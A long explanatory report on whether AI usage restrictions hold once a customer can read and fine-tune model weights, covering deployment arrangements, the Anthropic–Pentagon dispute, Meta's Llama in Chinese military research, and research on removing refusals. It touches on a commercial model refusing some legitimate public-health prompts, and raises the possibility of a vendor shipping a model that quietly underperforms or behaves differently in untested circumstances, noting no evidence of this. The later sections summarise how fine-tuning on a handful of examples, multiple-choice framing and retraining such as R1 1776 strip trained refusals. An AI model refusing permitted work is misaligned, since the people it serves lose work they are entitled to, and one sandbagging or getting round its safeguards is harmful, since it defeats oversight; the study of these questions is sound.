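# Can usage restrictions survive when the customer holds the weights and can fine-tune them

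## What it means for a customer to hold the weights

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually set usage restrictions, which are rules about what customers may use the models for. Anthropic, for example, has forbidden the US military to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. While a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for breaches and cut off a customer who commits them. Governments often want the model on their own network instead, sometimes one with no link to the outside world. Some want a copy they can alter. What happens to the restrictions then depends largely on who can read and change the model's weights.

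### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *AI Model Weights*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines them as the numerical values that a model has learned during training. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training software sets the weights automatically. It gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next token, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

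A model's knowledge, tone and refusals are all stored in the same set of numbers, its weights. The file that holds them has no separate list of rules that someone could find and delete, and no protected section where the rules are kept. It is an ordinary file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, using far fewer examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it learns their format. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who can fine-tune the model afterwards can teach it to stop refusing. NTIA notes that customising a model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expects the gap to keep growing.

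Low-rank adapters, usually known as LoRA, further reduce the hardware needed for fine-tuning. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry, while an adapter leaves the original table W unchanged and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. With an adapter of rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The computer still has to run the whole model during training, but it keeps training records only for the small tables. This saves memory because those records take up most of the memory in ordinary fine-tuning. The user gets a small file that they can attach to the weights, detach or add permanently.

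The small correction that LoRA trains cannot express every possible change to a model's weights, but it is often enough to alter how willing the model is to answer. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, lists LoRA among the methods that make such changes easy. A user can also change a model without new data by merging it with another model, pruning weights, or interfering with its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

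### The ladder of access

Several arrangements fall between using a model through a website and holding its weights, and sales language tends to blur the differences. In the table, "vendor" means the company that developed the model, and "host" means whoever operates the computers it runs on, often a cloud company.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can change them | Who sees the outputs | Who pushes updates |
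|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Vendor or host | Vendor; the customer can order fine-tuning where the vendor sells it | Customer, and the vendor or host | Vendor, at will |
| Vendor-run government cloud | Vendor or host | As for the public API | Customer; vendor or host as far as the contract allows | Vendor, on terms agreed with the customer |
| Classified cloud that the vendor cannot see into | A cleared host or contractor; the customer, if it gets the files | Whoever can read them | Customer, and perhaps the host | Nobody from outside; the vendor delivers a new model and the customer admits it |
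| Sealed on-premise machine | Nobody on the site, while the seal holds | Vendor, by supplying a new sealed copy | Customer | Vendor if there is a connection; otherwise the customer loads what the vendor sends |
| Readable weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back. Even with an API, the model's developer does not always see those requests and answers. Many customers reach models through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS. According to AWS's technical documentation page *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that only AWS's own team operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

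A government cloud gives an agency its own isolated instance of the same service. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how the US nuclear weapons laboratory set up a separate ChatGPT in its own portion of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions.

On classified networks, the vendor can no longer see how its model is used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes this arrangement in detail. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. Changing the model means replacing it completely with a new one, after the cloud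 providers and the Pentagon have tested the replacement. These limits on Anthropic do not imply that Pentagon officials can open the weight files, which may be held by a cloud company under contract.

"On-premise" means that the machine is on the customer's site, and "air-gapped" means that it has no connection to outside networks. Under either arrangement, the customer may or may not be able to read the weights. Google sells its Gemini models in both forms. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes running them on hardware that Google manages and connects to the customer's local network. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* describes a newer version in which the customer may own the hardware outright, but the weights are held only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

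Disk encryption would not be enough for this. elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a computer normally has to decrypt data to work with it, and the operating system and its administrators can then read the weights out of memory. Confidential computing uses hardware meant to prevent this. Dell, which builds servers for the Google product, says the model stays encrypted all the way from system memory to GPU memory.

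Physical custody is also a poor guide to whether a customer can read the weights. An OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Whether the laboratory could then read them depends on whether the files were encrypted and who had the key.

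The ladder therefore combines two separate factors. The network connection largely determines who sees the outputs and who can push an update, while the ability to read the weights determines who can change the model. A sealed machine in a ministry's basement may give the ministry less power over the weights than a classified cloud run by a friendly contractor, even though the sealed machine is lower in the table.

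If the customer can read the weights, NTIA's account of open release largely applies, whether the customer downloaded an open-weight model or received a private copy under contract. The developer can't withdraw the weights or moderate their use, and anyone with a copy can pass it on.

### Three places for a restriction

A developer can write a usage restriction into the contract, enforce it through the safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring that run around the model as separate programs), or build it into the model itself, for example by training refusals or leaving out knowledge. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found similar layers in the commercial version of Claude: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy.

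The contract's terms remain on paper in every arrangement, but the vendor's ability to enforce them varies. On a public API or a vendor-run government cloud, someone can notice a breach and suspend the account. On the Pentagon's classified systems, the court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The vendor of a sealed machine can still refuse to supply the next version. Once the customer can read the weights, a vendor that somehow learns of a breach can do little except go to court. NTIA observes that licences with behavioural conditions can be hard to enforce.

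The safety stack weakens earlier, because whoever runs the computers controls it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fairly strong version for two recent Claude models. AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it can suspend a customer. It does not share the retained traffic with the developer. In a government cloud, the vendor and the agency agree on what the stack does. The Pentagon's version of Claude has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. A vendor could put filters inside a sealed machine along with the weights. The filters would still block requests, but without a connection they could not alert anyone outside. A customer who can read the weights can run the model without the stack.

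Only a restriction in the model itself travels with the file. It mostly holds at every level of access up to the sealed machine, because the customer cannot retrain weights it cannot read. Users can still get past a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak), and the vendor cannot count the attempts on a network it cannot see. Vendors that sell fine-tuning through an API give customers another way around the restriction, though they can screen the training data. A customer with readable weights can change them directly.

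Restrictions of this kind are blunt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, found that it refused some prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for a public health agency. Such restrictions also worry governments because they stay in the model after delivery. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the department considered authorised. That fear is compatible with the California finding that Anthropic has no access after delivery, because a vendor could have trained the restrictions into the model beforehand.

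### A banned use and a missing capability

If an office manager asks a model to summarise two hundred messages from a staff group chat and list who disagreed with whom, any current model will do it. If the messages were instead intercepted from people who never knew that anyone was reading, the task would require the same skill, so a model that can summarise the group chat can also summarise the intercepts.

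The military version of Anthropic's policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and banned mass surveillance of Americans. Both involve reading large amounts of other people's communications. They differ in whose communications are collected, how many people the collection covers and under what legal authority, and little of that need appear in the text that reaches the model. Refusal training can catch a request that states its purpose, but if a customer leaves the purpose out or submits one conversation at a time, the model has no grounds to refuse. Making the model unable to do this work would also make it unable to summarise, so nobody would buy it.

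Some weapons work is different because it depends on specialist knowledge that most customers never need. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out of a model or remove it later, and a model without it will fail at the task even if it doesn't refuse. To get around this restriction, the customer has to add the missing knowledge rather than only remove a refusal.

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare partly on the ground that Claude was not reliable enough. Removing the model's refusals would not make it more reliable, so a government that did this could end up with a model that is willing to do the job but picks the wrong target.

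### When a restriction counts as stripped

A claim that someone has "removed the safeguards" from a model can mean very little, because the model may now agree to every request but answer in gibberish. In the following chapters, a restriction counts as stripped when the model does the forbidden task, it keeps most of its general ability, and the change cost less than getting another model.

The first two conditions follow Hossain and colleagues, who count a model as successfully tampered with when it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities. In their main comparison, they accept only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%, so a model that scored 50 must still score at least 45. Without this limit, they got models that scored as more harmful but had lost much of the competence that would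 make them dangerous. One exam is a rough measure of general ability, but when the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, so did scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79 to 89% of cases. The 10% limit is a convention, and a buyer with one narrow job for the model might accept a bigger loss.

Hossain and colleagues have no equivalent of the third condition, which is there because a customer always has alternatives. They say the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only several months, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. If retraining a vendor's model costs more than switching to a rival's, the safeguard has done all that a safeguard on one model can do, even though the forbidden work may go ahead on another. Under this test, some restrictions also give the customer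 nothing to strip from the weights. If a model never refused to summarise intercepts, for example, a ban on that work existed only in the contract or the safety stack.

The customer here is a state, meaning a government body with its own computing power, engineers, data and legal powers. For example, by August 2025 Los Alamos was running o3 on a classified network on its Venado machine, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Such a body probably also has staff who already test models before deployment, and files on the subjects that a developer might leave out of training. It need not be able to build a leading model from scratch, since a state that could do so would have less reason to buy one.

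A state has legal powers that ordinary customers lack. In the same February meeting, Hegseth warned that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. A state can also keep its work secret, so the vendor may never find out that anyone has changed the model on a classified network.

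## Restrictions by contract: Llama in Chinese military research and Claude on Pentagon networks

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models for download, under terms that forbid their use for military purposes, warfare or espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to the Chinese army had used a Llama model for military work. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science, had published a paper that June about a model they called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions that would help commanders make decisions.

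The researchers claimed that ChatBIT reached roughly 90% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this, so the figure is very weak evidence, and they did not say whether anyone in the army was using the model. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. A Meta executive pointed out that this is tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a model's original training, and doubted that it added much capability. That may well be right, but it is little reassurance about the licence, because Meta had already trained the model to read and summarise.

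Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It added that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Meta had the contractual right to end the researchers' licence and tell them to delete the model, but it could not check whether they had done so, and a court judgment against a Chinese military institute would be very hard to enforce in China. Meta knew of the breach only because the researchers had published their work, and it would not have known about a secret project.

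Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. The Chinese researchers had never asked for an exception to the licence, but the American firms had needed one because they intended to obey it.

### Claude Gov and the two bans

Anthropic was in a stronger position with the Pentagon than Meta was with the Chinese army. It knew its customer, had a signed agreement and could withhold the next model. The partnership began in 2024, and in 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also granted the company Top Secret clearances after 18 months of vetting.

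Much of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It describes Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national-security customers with different guardrails from the commercial versions. For example, ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material, while Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it well. Anthropic had therefore already loosened some of the restrictions in the model itself, so limits on use depended more on the contract.

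The contract consisted of Anthropic's usual usage policy plus an addendum for government. Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* explains how the company decided what such customers could do. Anthropic might let carefully selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on domestic surveillance, the design or use of weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. In choosing agencies, it considered their legal powers, their independent and democratic oversight, and their willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. These are sensible criteria for a customer the company won't be able to monitor, but how well an agency meets them can change after an election or the appointment of a new secretary.

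According to Anthropic, the Pentagon at first did not object to the bans and steadily expanded its use of Claude. But in September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Its chief executive gave the reasons publicly the following February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human, and he offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. He objected to mass surveillance because the law lets the US government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing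 and associations without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble those scattered records into a picture of each person's life across a whole population.

The dispute was therefore about the word "lawful". If buying and analysing those records is legal, a contract that permits all lawful uses permits exactly what Anthropic wanted to prevent. A ban that covered only illegal surveillance would have added little, since the law already forbids it. The department's supporters object to a vendor restricting lawful uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The objection has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic. But the Pentagon was free to buy from another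 vendor, as Amodei said in his statement.

### The break

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later court opinion, press reports in the court file identified the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, later cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether the company would leave its software running.

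Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on social media that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws, and the Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement. Newsday reported that OpenAI then struck its own deal with the department.

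The department acted as though sabotage was not imminent. On the day the notices arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months, and the department's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove them. Anthropic argued in its brief that an agency cannot call a risk too urgent for a 30-day notice period and then tolerate it for six months. It also quoted the government's admission that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the term.

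### What Anthropic could change, and when

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an operational veto" over the military. He claimed that the company could disable its technology or secretly alter Claude before or during combat, and cited its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

Anthropic answered that it could do nothing of the kind once the Pentagon was using a model. It said that it had no access to Claude on classified systems, could not see how anyone used it, and could not run classifiers, probes or any other monitoring there. The deployed model was static, so it would not change on its own, and Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch and could not slip in an update. It also said that it could not enforce its own usage policy. To settle the matter, it had proposed contract language disclaiming any operational veto.

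To prove that it was no threat to military operations, Anthropic had to explain in a public filing that the Pentagon could break both of its usage restrictions without the company knowing or being able to stop it. This was an awkward defence for a company trying to keep those restrictions, because a convincing argument also made them seem less useful.

Michael filed a further declaration that separated what Anthropic could do before delivery from what it could do afterwards. For the period after delivery, he mentioned that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that these engineers could access the model only with the department's permission and under its supervision. The California court's findings about Anthropic's lack of access fit Anthropic's account, and nothing either side has described amounts to a hidden way in.

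The two sides largely agreed, though, about what Anthropic could do before delivery. Anthropic's own evidence conceded that it could influence how its models behaved for the Pentagon, but "only prior to operational deployment". Anthropic responded that the government tests every version thoroughly before using it. Testing should find a model that openly refuses to plan a drone strike, but it is less likely to find one that does slightly worse work on some tasks or behaves differently only in circumstances the testers didn't think of. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did or planned anything like that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the department changed its case during the lawsuit, first arguing that the company could control a running model and later that it could alter each new version before delivery.

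None of this establishes whether the Pentagon could read Claude's weights or fine-tune the model. Michael's claim was about Anthropic's power to change the weights, and Anthropic's replies were also about Anthropic. The testing Anthropic described let the government probe any aspect of the model's behaviour, but that requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. The Pentagon used Claude through partners' platforms, and the partners may have held the weights.

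There are weak hints that the Pentagon either couldn't modify Claude itself or didn't want to. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards, and it treated the company as the only source of new versions. An agency with readable weights and good engineers could have retrained Claude to drop unwanted refusals. But the dispute was over contract terms, which retraining would not have changed. The Pentagon may also have preferred to have a supplier maintain the model rather than maintain an altered copy itself. The case therefore doesn't prove either that the US military can modify Claude or that it can't.

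### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September 2026 in case No. 26-1049, which concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on, deny or disrupt its operation. Congress had Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment in mind. Anthropic argued that everything on the list is a hostile act done in secret, and that a company does the opposite when it states its terms openly and refuses to change them. It added that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the Pentagon wanted.

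Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". To the point about the missing kill switch, they replied that Anthropic decides how Claude will behave whenever it trains a successor, and that the military has to keep taking successors because it cannot rely on software "trapped in amber". On this reading, a developer that trains a model not to do something the military wants is manipulating the product to deny its function.

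Katsas had signalled this at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he proposed setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the government would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

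The majority was right about the technology, because a vendor that cannot touch a deployed model still has a great deal of control over its successor. Anthropic did not address this when it stressed that the deployed copy is static. But every company that trains its own models has the same control, since it chooses how new versions behave, and all of these models are opaque. Anthropic had argued that signing "all lawful uses" would not have reduced any of these risks, and the majority gave no technical reply in its reasoning.

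The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied with an argument about trust. She told the judges that Anthropic had grown more hostile in negotiations and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon could do with ordinary procurement powers. It is a weaker reason for a designation that also stops other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. But the majority thought Hegseth was entitled to "a clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into each contractor's uses.

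Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She added that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

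Her warning matters for any developer that responds to a weak contract by training the ban into the model, because under the majority's reading that training is itself a ground for exclusion. But the 2018 law does not let the government make a vendor retrain a model, so a developer willing to lose the business can still build its models as it likes.

### The California ruling and the appeals

The other designation rested on an older procurement statute, section 3252 of the military code, and went before Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. She provisionally blocked it in March, finding no sound basis for inferring from Anthropic's "forthright insistence on the usage restrictions" that the company would become a saboteur. On 27 August 2026 she set it aside. She described the government's evidence for its actions as "slim" and held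 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines the risk more narrowly, but the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's speech motivated the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Hegseth's post about rhetoric and ideology makes that distinction hard to maintain, although the government's statement that a signature would have prevented everything supports it.

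Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless a court rules otherwise.

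### Enforcing a term when nobody can see the breach

Suppose the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's version and then used Claude on a classified network to sift Americans' location records. Anthropic would have had no logs or alerts. Its best chance of finding out would have been a press report or a contractor's remark, which seems to be roughly how it came to ask about the Maduro operation. Michael then used the question against it. A vendor that relies on informal questions to check compliance with its contract now knows that the customer may treat a question as a threat.

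If Anthropic did learn of a breach, it could end the contract, but that would not disable the copy already in use. It could only withhold later versions, and how much that affects a state depends on how quickly the old model becomes outdated. Anthropic also could not easily leave at once, because Amodei had promised to keep Claude available through any transition, and Hegseth demanded six months of service even as he called the company a security risk.

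Going to court would be harder. The US Court of Federal Claims hears contract claims against the government, but it mostly awards money, and a software company would struggle to put a figure on what it loses when an agency surveils somebody else. A vendor that supplies its model through a partner usually has no contract with the government to sue on. Secrecy is another obstacle. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent judges from deciding a contractor's defence, they should leave both sides where they were when the suit was filed. A vendor trying to prove what happened on a classified network could easily get the same result.

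The remaining check is the people who use the system. Analysts, contractors' engineers and agency lawyers would know about a large surveillance programme, and one of them might object. Under a 1998 law, American intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to Congress. But that route exists for serious abuses and breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a lawful use that breaks only a supplier's terms. Telling the supplier could be a crime if the details are classified.

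Besides a promise to follow the restrictions, the contract could require the agency to keep logs, admit an auditor with the right clearance, or have a named official certify each year that nobody had used the model for the banned purposes. An official may hesitate to sign a false statement even if no outsider could catch it. It is unclear whether a government that refused two bans would accept an auditor.

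Reputation gives a vendor some leverage, mostly before the contract is signed. Anthropic's public refusal drew support from 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. The refusal also lost the company the agreement and, by Anthropic's own evidence, put hundreds of millions of dollars or more in other contracts at risk.

Even so, the Pentagon's conduct suggests that an unenforceable term can have some effect. Anthropic said that Hegseth had never claimed any intention of using Claude for either banned purpose. Because the company could not have detected a breach, the department could have signed the contract and ignored the bans. But it fought for months to remove them, and when Anthropic sued over the designations, it defended the designations in two courts. Principle and pride may explain part of that. But a large agency also has lawyers who read its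 contracts and contractors who don't want to lose their licences, and many of them will follow a written term even if no one outside is watching. The effect is likely to be weakest in a small classified programme that few of those lawyers hear about.

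## Removing refusals from a model

A trained refusal works even on an isolated network and, unlike a contract term, does not depend on anyone choosing to obey it. But a customer with access to the weights can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing. Researchers and companies have done this to open-weight models since at least 2023 and measured how many refusals remained and how much ability the models lost.

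### How a model learns to refuse

After its main training, a model only continues text, so developers have to teach it to refuse. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes how they usually do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. This training changes the weights so that phrases such as "I can't help with that" become more probable after harmful requests.

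Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows supervised fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised fine-tuned version. Some developers skip the second model and train the chat model directly on the compared pairs.

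None of these steps requires the model to forget anything. A refusal gets a good score whether or not the model could have answered, and the penalty favours small changes. A model that learnt chemistry from textbooks can therefore learn to refuse some chemistry questions while keeping all of its knowledge of chemistry.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked two small open-weight models 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question several times in open-ended form and counted the refusals, then asked the same questions as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they were right about as often on questions they had refused in open-ended form as on questions they had never refused. This shows that the models still had the knowledge when they refused.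 It doesn't show that they could do dangerous work, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than writing a usable procedure.

The same paper also examined the models' internal activations. With open-ended questions, the refusal signal built up gradually from layer to layer. With multiple-choice questions, the model selected an answer letter in its middle layers, and the refusal signal never formed.

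Adding refusals to a model also takes few examples. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of Chinese political censorship in the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a different model, with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. Afterwards the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed roughly the same. It also began to censor some Chinese political topics that the 30 examples had not covered. This result makes it less surprising that a modest number of examples can remove refusals.

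### R1 1776

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. It was one of the strongest open reasoning models at the time, but it refused to answer or repeated the Chinese government's position when asked about subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. This could spoil answers to ordinary business questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

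Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 but said it could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", as eWeek reported. In February 2025 Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Whereas the ChatBIT case involved Chinese researchers ignoring an American company's usage restriction, here an American company removed a restriction that reflects Chinese regulation, which requires models to uphold "Core Socialist Values".

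The article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had censored. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts that touched on them. Perplexity's team produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the result. They then tested both models on 1,000 varied prompts about frequently censored topics, with people and AI models judging the answers. The original model censored about 85% of the prompts, while the judges found no censorship in the retrained model's answers.

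Retraining barely changed the model's general ability. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of hard math problems from a school competition, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, and the original and retrained models scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on three broader tests. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the reasoning as "on par" with the original. R1 1776 seems to meet the first two conditions for a stripped restriction, since it does the forbidden task and keeps its general ability. It surely meets the third, because retraining on 40,000 examples costs far less than building another model of that size.

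Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test, so outside checks matter. *R1dacted* reports that R1 1776 censored none of 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. The researchers had also found a way of prompting the original R1 that produced full answers to about 98% of the same prompts, which is further evidence that the model already had the knowledge. When they asked GPT-4.1 which model's answer was more factual, it chose the original's 58% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges make mistakes, but it is plausible that Perplexity's training made the model more likely to answer without adding to its knowledge.

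Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found censorship that Perplexity had missed. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics, checks which ones the model refuses, and uses those to look for more, so it doesn't need a fixed list of questions. They ran it on a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision (16 bits per weight), the model answered on all the politically sensitive topics. A copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused ten groups of topics and answered a question about Tiananmen Square with DeepSeek's stock apology.

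A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the compressed version while testing the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Rager and colleagues don't establish why the censorship returned. The retraining may have moved the relevant weights only slightly, so that rounding them to 8 bits undid part of the change.

The two outside studies disagree about DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight version of R1. *R1dacted* found censorship in 0.15% of its prompts, while Rager and colleagues found refusals on nearly every Chinese political topic they looked at. The studies used different questions and may have run the model differently, so a claim that a model is free of some restriction depends on how it was tested. A state customer may compress a model to fit the hardware on an isolated network, so it would have to test the copy it runs. But a few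 leftover refusals are a small problem for a customer that can retrain the model again.

### How few examples it takes

Perplexity used 40,000 examples because it wanted good answers on hundreds of topics. Far fewer are enough to make a model stop refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models of that period on small sets of harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested each model on 330 other harmful requests, based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often an answer got the worst score.

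| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Meta and OpenAI had used at least thousands of examples to teach these models to refuse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of complying with harmful requests undid most of that training, and the model also began to comply with kinds of requests that were not among the ten. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time made only fairly superficial changes to a model.

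The researchers didn't have GPT-3.5's weights, so they sent their examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose screening let the examples through. Screening may have improved since then, but a customer that fine-tunes a model on its own computers doesn't face any. Ten other examples, all harmless, taught the model to be obedient and raised GPT-3.5's rate to 87.3%. None of the moderation systems the researchers tried flagged any of these ten.

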